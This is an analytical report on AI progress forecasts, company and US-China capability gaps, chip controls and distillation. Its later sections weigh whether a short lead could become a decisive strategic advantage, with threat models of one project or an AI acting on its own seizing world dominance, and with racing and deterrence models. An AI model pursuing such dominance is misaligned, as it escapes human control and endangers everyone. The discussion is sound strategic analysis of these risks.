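The wording of a question also affects forecasts more than it should. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the predicted date for machines that could take over every occupation was 69 years later than the one for machines that do every task better than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so no fact about AI could justify that gap. The word "occupation" probably makes people think of trust, responsibility and other things a list of tasks leaves out, which may be a reason to doubt the earlier date.

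The dates of the surveys explain some of the remaining difference. AI Impacts asked its questions in December 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points in the 21 months before that and about 25 in the 21 months after. The FRI panel answered before Astra and before METR's work inside Anthropic. Individuals have revised their views within weeks, as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did when he moved his median for an SAR from about 2030 to 2027 in response to METR's report.

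Mowshowitz thinks much of this revision should have happened months earlier. He asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to conclude, given what AI companies were already saying publicly. If the report mostly confirmed existing evidence, it doesn't justify changing a forecast by three years. Alternatively, those forecasters may have distrusted the companies' figures and had good reason to wait for an independent assessment.

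Insiders should have an advantage in forecasting because they see models before the public does, and Christiano complains that AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the question. But insiders don't all see acceleration. Google's safety report and OpenAI's November data are much less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic, so insiders' forecasts may depend partly on where they work.

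People's forecasts also influence which field they choose. Someone who expects AGI soon has a strong reason to join an AI company or a group that studies its dangers, while someone who finds the idea silly will work on something else. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about AI as a small world, in which Christiano and Cotra are married to each other, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. When such people agree, they have not reached their views independently. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that alarm can help safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to treat that as the full explanation.

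Surveys of conference authors have the opposite selection problem. A researcher can publish at a leading conference on medical scans or recommendation systems without following the strongest general models. These surveys avoid relying on a small circle, but they include many people with no special knowledge of the question.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. In August 2025, Todd had made his own forecasts as a member of FRI's panel, and those for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most.

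| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
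| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem | AI Impacts' survey: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was wrong by almost 30 years. Todd himself had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Whether or not OpenAI's solution holds up, the Riemann proof in November left little doubt about the size of the error, even after accounting for Alpöge's part in the proof.

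The LiveCodeBench Pro outcome is less certain, because one published figure for the benchmark is 53% and another is 33%. The two may well describe different conditions, since the problems range from easy to very hard and a score also depends on the number of attempts and the tools that a model gets. Todd's forecast of 23% was too low either way. Measured as odds of success, the result was 1.6 times his forecast if the score was 33%, and 3.8 times if it was 53%.

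Forecasts over shorter periods were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about the end of 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The clear miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

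Those respondents therefore expected higher FrontierMath scores by the end of 2025 than most of FRI's panel expected a year later. This is probably because a survey about particular AI benchmarks attracts people who already follow them, whereas FRI's panel includes superforecasters whose forecasting records come from other subjects.

FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) also says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to take more than five years to reach a FrontierMath score that it almost reached in 13 months, so his estimate was too long by a factor of about five. If the panel's 24-year estimate for AGI were too long by the same factor, its median would move from 2050 to about 2031. That is still later than 2028, and the correction is crude, because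 an error about mathematics problems may not carry over to whole jobs.

*AI 2027* has held up better than most of these forecasts. When it came out in April 2025, Alexander told the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that forecasts this detailed usually end in total humiliation. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. In August, the scenario's authors estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. If that continued, something the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between about May 2028 and March 2029.

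The authors were grading their own work, and the result depends heavily on the choice of measures. Naam's figures for real work make the same scenario look far too fast. Todd also points out that *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely course of events rather than their median forecast. The median is later when delays can be much longer than advances. A builder may think six months is the most likely time for a job and still expect that it will probably take longer.

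### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known predictions about AI have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 of them and had judged five by September 2026. Four had failed: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, Amodei's about code, and one about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The one that came true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He had a bet on it with Christiano, who lost.

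This small sample overstates how often forecasters expect things too early. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be extreme, and it uses AI models to check its verdicts. Some verdicts also depend on definitions, since many programmers were already using agents in 2025.

In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Eleven months later, he told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic, though not everywhere, and that people had read too much into the prediction. Mowshowitz thinks the prediction was still clearly wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so even at Anthropic the share may still have been below 90%.

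Todd suggests adjusting company leaders' forecasts because what they say will happen in six months has tended to take 6 to 18 months. Applying the same adjustment to Amodei's statement in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one or two years away gives a range from early 2027 to early 2032. Todd based the rule on much shorter forecasts, after seeing how they had turned out. It does suggest that the leaders have been closer to right than the surveys, but it still leaves a good chance that expert-level AI arrives after 2028.

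### From test scores to whole jobs

Hinton's mistake shows that a forecast about AI's abilities can be a poor guide to its effect on jobs. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a failure because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Those figures measure employment, not how well AI read scans in 2021. But Hinton based his advice about training on his forecast about scans, and the advice was bad.

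The forecasts in Todd's review were off by less on measures closer to ordinary work. Progress on FrontierMath was more than three years ahead of his forecast. METR's 80% time horizon was about eight months ahead of what most people expected, and revenue was at least five months ahead of the superforecasters' prediction. AI's share of work tasks was 5.7%, compared with a forecast of 4%. This pattern would be expected if benchmarks improved faster than AI's usefulness, and it is a good reason not to adjust forecasts about jobs by as much as the mathematics forecast was off.

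However, revenue did grow faster than expected, which suggests that companies find AI useful for real work. They may mostly be buying help for people who keep their jobs, so sales could rise even if AI cannot do any of those jobs alone. The new freelance scores are stronger evidence that AI can complete whole projects. If independent results confirm them, people who assumed AI would stay weak at such projects underestimated it, as others did in mathematics.

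Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd did too, although he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. These correct predictions are weak evidence for whether optimists or sceptics are right about AI's abilities, because both groups expected employers to adopt it slowly.

Alexander estimates only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them. By that estimate, if AI became that capable at the end of 2027, there would be a 75% chance that people were still doing most of those jobs at the end of 2030.

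## How far ahead the leading companies and countries are

The company that builds expert-level AI can use it at once, even if employers take years to adopt it. The size of its advantage depends on how soon its rivals have something as good. On public measures, the leading company is usually only weeks ahead of the next, and the United States is a little over half a year ahead of China.

### Seven weeks at the top

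GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the top position had changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. OpenAI's o1 stayed there for just over three months, the longest of any model after GPT-4.

In some of these changes, a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaia counts only 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one company to another. Many changes were also very small. When GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead in March 2026, it scored about one point more than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap almost completely. At 15 points a year, seven weeks of progress adds only two points.

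There is a leading group of companies rather than a single leader. In late April 2026, the best models Epoch had scored from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, which is equivalent to three to four months of progress.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the best one is a rough guide to the AI that any well-funded organisation can have. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for noise, it recalculated the models' scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the leading model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at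 least 5% of these recalculations.

The four-month estimate rests on a generous test. If the open-weight model must score higher than the frontier model, the average lag rises to six months. The average capability gap was 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). According to Epoch AI's trend data, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress. The lag is therefore closer to six or seven months than to four.

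Even this may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise them more aggressively for the public tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated company networks, it was almost seven months behind. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up.

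AISI warned that they might not match the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports that caution. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported.

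### The United States and China

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the more recent gap at 6.5 months.

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of translating software into another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

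CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer. But it committed to a set of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Its estimate also fits Epoch's finding about private tests.

The reaction to Kimi K3 shows how misleading a public ranking can be. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and had finished ahead of it in a ranking by Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, and the ranking does not test whether a model can break into a computer or finish a week's work.

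Reports that give the gap as a percentage are even less informative. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but American sources have published similar numbers. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites Stanford University's figure of 2.7%, which is based on Arena scores of 1,503 and 1,464 in March.

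A difference of 39 Arena points means that people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. Expressing the gap as 2.7% has little meaning because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models.

By late November, the gap seemed to be growing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47.

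### Models that the public cannot use

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled depends on three of them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, says AI companies can also do far more than an ordinary user with the same model, because they run it with something like 10,000 times as much computing power. That number is a loose guess, but a company can afford to run thousands of agents at once on its own research.

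Companies also offer some abilities only to selected customers. Epoch AI notes that leading developers may hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company starts keeping its models private for longer, its lead as measured by released models will shrink even as its real lead grows.

Companies seldom say when their staff start to use a new model, so how long they have it before release is mostly unknown. Two cases give lower limits, but they don't show how long a typical model stays inside a company. Anthropic finished training one of its three unreleased models in July, and the public still could not use it at least about three months later, when METR ended its work on 29 October. OpenAI announced results from its unreleased mathematics model in September and had not released the model by 6 October.

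Three months of progress adds about 4 ECI points at 15 points a year, or 7.5 points at twice that pace. A company that seems to be six months ahead of an open-weight rival could be nine months ahead once its unreleased models are counted. The rival may have unreleased models too, which outsiders know even less about, and those would cancel part of the difference. For its risk report in the spring, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American companies.

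### Computing power and chip controls

The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and manufactures about 50 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours. China's share of the world's computing power is larger than its share of production because Chinese companies use American chips, which are expected to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

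China struggles to make the best chips itself because it can't buy the most advanced manufacturing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. It also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need, and US rules have banned sales of that memory to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16% of the AI chips it made in 2026.

Chinese companies have found several ways to get American chips. In January 2026 the US approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect the domestic industry. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for gaming and design and fall just below the export limits. Smugglers brought in other chips, in one case replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented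 brand.

The largest source was computing power rented in other countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there on about 300 rented servers and take the model home.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for large computing services that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would need about seven months to do the computing that Epoch estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Below the threshold, a company could still adapt an existing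 model but would struggle to train a new flagship. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

The rule's effect depends on how the US government applies it. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which officials will decide on case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Earlier enforcement suggests that controls can work. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

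Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. Unnamed people told Reuters that if it lost all of this computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Its rival Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the release could now be delayed until 2027.

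Other companies may suffer less. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether these systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

### How followers catch up

A 16-fold disadvantage in computing power should put China further behind than it is. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this disadvantage would put Chinese developers about 13 months behind if nothing else helped them.

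Growth rates from Cunningham and colleagues lead to the same answer. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, the effective computing power behind the best models grows 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good software but a sixteenth of the leader's computing power is about 13 months behind. A developer with a quarter of it is about six and a half months behind, roughly China's current lag. Something is therefore helping Chinese developers about as much as having four times as many chips would.

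The Institute for Progress thinks this is mostly distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Distillation is much cheaper than discovering how to produce the answers through reinforcement learning. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including more than 151 million by Alibaba in three months.

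Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter rules against them, so its count warrants some caution. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of original design changes. Brookings, an American research institute, also argues that distillation can't explain all of China's progress, since Chinese developers have published innovations that American researchers recognise. Better methods and distillation would both reduce the lag, and the 13-month calculation can't separate their effects.

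The distinction matters because American companies can block distillation but not original research. Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation harder. The people who spoke to Reuters said this had delayed Zhipu and Moonshot, and that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. One company's safeguards will therefore achieve little if a rival with an almost equally good model has weaker ones. A company can prevent distillation completely by not releasing a model, but then it gives up the sales.

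Published methods help every follower, including American ones. If software efficiency triples every year and the methods spread, a model that cost $900 million to train would cost about $300 million a year later and $100 million the year after. Leading companies can slow that spread by publishing less, as Anthropic did when it removed most of the technical evidence from METR's report.

Secrecy works less well when researchers change jobs. After Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Meta formed a new team that summer. The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was less than three ECI points behind the best model then available. Meta had also spent heavily on computing power, so hiring alone doesn't explain its recovery. Few trailing companies have both the chips and the money to attract such a team. China has plenty of talent, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers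 did their first degree there and a growing share of them stay. But its six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

A rival that stole the leading model's parameters could close the gap overnight without paying to train it, but would still need chips to run many copies and to train the next model. The AI Futures Project makes this argument about its *AI 2027* scenario, in which China steals both research secrets and finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less computing power. A scenario isn't evidence, but a stolen model would be more useful to a country with plenty of chips.

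Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to the 13 months one would estimate from computing power alone. A lead of 24 months would require something more, such as a further fall in China's share of chips or AI that speeds up research mainly for the leader.

### When the leader speeds up

At 15 ECI points a year, a follower that is four months behind is 5 points behind. How that gap changes depends on who speeds up and when. The table shows the gap a year later if one or both sides double their pace to 30 points a year.

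| Who speeds up | Gap after a year | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| Both at the same moment | 5 points | 2 months | 2 months |
| The leader now, the follower four months later | 10 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| Only the leader | 20 points | 8 months | 16 months |

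If the follower speeds up four months after the leader, the lag in months stays the same but the gap in capability doubles. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows by 15 points a year. Published estimates of the lag would understate this problem, because Epoch and CAISI measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. They would report a lag of eight months when the follower, at its own pace, would need 16 months to reach the leader's present level.

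A follower may speed up later or not at all, depending on why the leader sped up. If AI speeds up research as soon as it is good enough, the follower will get the same benefit when its own models reach that level. If the benefit also requires enough chips to run huge numbers of agents and test their ideas, a follower with a sixteenth of the computing power will get much less of it. AI-led research would then make a shortage of chips matter more, and distillation could not fully make up for that shortage.

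The public data for early 2026 look like the case in which neither side speeds up. In Epoch's figures, the best closed model's score rose from 154.2 at the start of January to 159.4 in late April, and the best open-weight model's rose from 146.5 to 151.6. Both gained about 5 points, and the gap was just under 8 points at both dates, although it varied between about 6 and 9.5 in between.

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the situation with its unreleased models looks more like the case in which only the leader speeds up. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace, and Google found no significant one, so a gap could also open up among American companies. Public scores did not yet show this gap in September, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's best released model on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Nobody outside the Chinese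 companies has comparable data on how much AI is speeding up those companies' research.

The delays at Moonshot and Zhipu would widen the gap even if no American company sped up. If Moonshot took a year instead of six months to achieve the same improvement, its pace would halve. A company that had been advancing by 15 points a year would then fall a further 7.5 points behind each year against a leader that kept its pace. But a longer interval might allow a bigger improvement in each release, so Kimi K4's scores will be better evidence of Moonshot's pace than its release date.

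## Whether a short lead could become lasting power

If one company pulled ahead by a few months, its rivals might catch up or, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), might never be able to. He asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The project could then form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

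Bostrom was writing about AI far beyond the best humans. Starting from expert-level AI, the argument has five steps:

- The developer can run a large number of copies.
- The copies speed up research, including research into better AI.
- The developer improves its AI faster than rivals can imitate it.
- It turns better AI into military, economic or political power.
- Nobody stops it in time.

The argument holds only if all five steps are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. Someone can therefore doubt the conclusion without refuting any single step, because confidence in it requires being quite sure of all five.

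### Who controls the copies, and what they add to research

Few people dispute that a developer can run copies of a trained model on as many chips as it can get, but it is less clear that all the copies would work for the leader. KatjaGrace notes that AI could be more capable in total than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies. In a dissenting view on the same page, Christiano expects a small group with a new technology to sell or lease it, because it becomes more useful as more people use it.

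AI companies now sell access to their released models and keep newer ones for their own staff for months. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research, so a company that thought it could become dominant would have a reason to sell less. But it also needs the revenue to buy more chips, and its rivals would take a sudden cut in sales as a warning.

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor doubt that the copies would speed up research very much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but most of the field has worked on one design, the Transformer, for most of the past decade. They refer to a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. Copies of a single model might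 focus on the same ideas even more than people do.

More than a year after the essay, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. That is evidence against the strongest form of this doubt. But a doubling is far from the explosive growth Bostrom had in mind, and nobody has shown that the speed-up sustains itself.

### How a lead of three months could grow

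Bostrom argues that a rival could start just behind the leader and still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose two companies follow the same path, three months apart. Each company's AI takes six months to double in ability the first time, and each doubling after that takes 20% less time than the last. At first the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. When the leader completes its eighth doubling, after about 25 months, its AI is just over 4 times as capable. Three months later it has completed its twelfth doubling and its AI is 16 times as capable, though the rival is still only three months behind. If every doubling took six months, the leader's AI would stay 1.4 times as capable.

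The leader's advantage therefore depends on what it can do in those three months. Christiano objects that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world combined. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he thought that unlikely.

AI companies have since closed part of that gap by growing. A company that spent $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annualised revenue in the summer of 2026, would need about a 150-fold rise to reach the same level. One reader replied to Christiano that a project might only have to outmatch the world's armies rather than its whole economy. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave his imagined team smaller than the world's militaries. The $65 billion company would reach that size with about a 15-fold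 rise. These increases are still very large, but no longer large enough to make the idea absurd.

A lead might also grow without an intelligence explosion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses historical cases to argue that gradual progress can still produce a decisive lead, despite the objection that imitation and coalitions erode any lead. He called this an argument by analogy and only one among many. *Decisive Economic Advantage* proposes an economic version, in which feedback makes an early lead compound until a follower can no longer restore the balance. For example, better models could bring in more customers, whose money would buy the chips for still better models.

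The public record so far doesn't show a short lead becoming lasting power. Companies have taken the top position from one another many times since GPT-4, and Meta recovered from a bad year within months. The best evidence for a lead that compounds comes from one company's unreleased models, which outsiders can't compare with its rivals' models.

### From better AI to power

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest on this question. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that intelligence alone doesn't supply it. Electric motors, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, retrained workers and changed how they managed them. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, so AI would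 have to acquire it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

Some knowledge comes only from experiments in the world, which take time and can hurt people. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of trial and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not freely test unsafe cars. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit to apply to new drugs and economic policies.

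They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised more money than professional canvassers doesn't refute this, because people often give to charity willingly.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow adoption and the speed limits. Adoption across the economy may also be the wrong thing to measure. A company can use its AI in its own laboratory immediately, and a government could give it to one army or intelligence service before the rest of the economy adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis, so they offer good evidence about economic power but little about military force.

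In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. He writes that a US-led coalition with no real advantage in numbers destroyed the Iraqi army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people. He puts its technological lead at 20 to 30 years and expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a short time.

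For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, military research would have to run 40 times as fast for the whole six months, and factories would have to build the new weapons almost as quickly. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup is for software, which doesn't have to be manufactured.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked can deter a rival with better technology, unless that rival learns to find and disable its missiles. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not come to dominate the world. Readers of KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. One thought early attacks on Soviet cities might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

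Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people avoid enormous gambles. That would help explain American restraint in the 1940s. It also makes the argument weaker for a company whose directors are still in control than for an AI acting on its own.

### Whether the leader's own government would step in

A company has no army with which to resist the state it operates in. Christiano thinks it much more likely that a government would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with stealing the world's resources. Bostrom expects large powers that foresee an intelligence explosion to monitor AI projects or take them over. He thought a small project designed for secrecy could escape notice, but the leading developers of 2026 need vast data centres and whole power stations, which are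 hard to hide.

A government can see data centers more easily than it can tell what the AI in them is doing. METR needed 11 weeks of privileged access to form an uncertain view of one company's progress. Bostrom also warned that officials might miss the danger if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

Confiscation would only transfer the advantage from the company to the state, which already controls the army, and foreign governments would have even more reason to worry.

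### What a race does to caution

The belief that the winner takes everything can be dangerous even if it is false, because it gives every competitor a reason to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this incentive.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

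A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a larger μ makes ability matter more compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is decisive if μ is 0.1 but makes little difference if μ is 10.

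Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

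s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this is above 1.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a level of care s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster.

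| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, while less enmity and a technology that rewards skill over recklessness reduce it. Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because when teams can see that they are close, the leader can't be very cautious without risking the lead. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

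This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open, because public test scores and reports on rivals' progress make it easier to see how close the race is. But the model doesn't let teams make agreements and check that others keep them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium.

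The model has one race with one finish, so a team cannot lose the lead and regain it, and it cannot steal or sabotage a rival's work. There is also no regulator in the model who could stop a careless team. Every team in the model knows exactly how much danger its choices create. In reality, companies disagree about the danger, and the most optimistic one may take the largest risks even if it has no enmity toward its rivals.

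Safety is also only a disadvantage in the model, whereas a careful developer can win because its product works. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and closed. They expect ordinary regulation to control such races industry by industry. That works when a failure kills a few people and the regulator can act before the next one, but it is much less reassuring if the first serious failure could be the disaster in the model.

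### States that threaten to sabotage one another

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang say they think rivals could stop a leading state before it won. They propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear threat of mutual destruction. If any state made an aggressive attempt at sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would make the attempt.

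AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends deterrence on the grounds that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure a threatened state such as Russia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would slow both sides instead of pushing each to speed up, as a race does.

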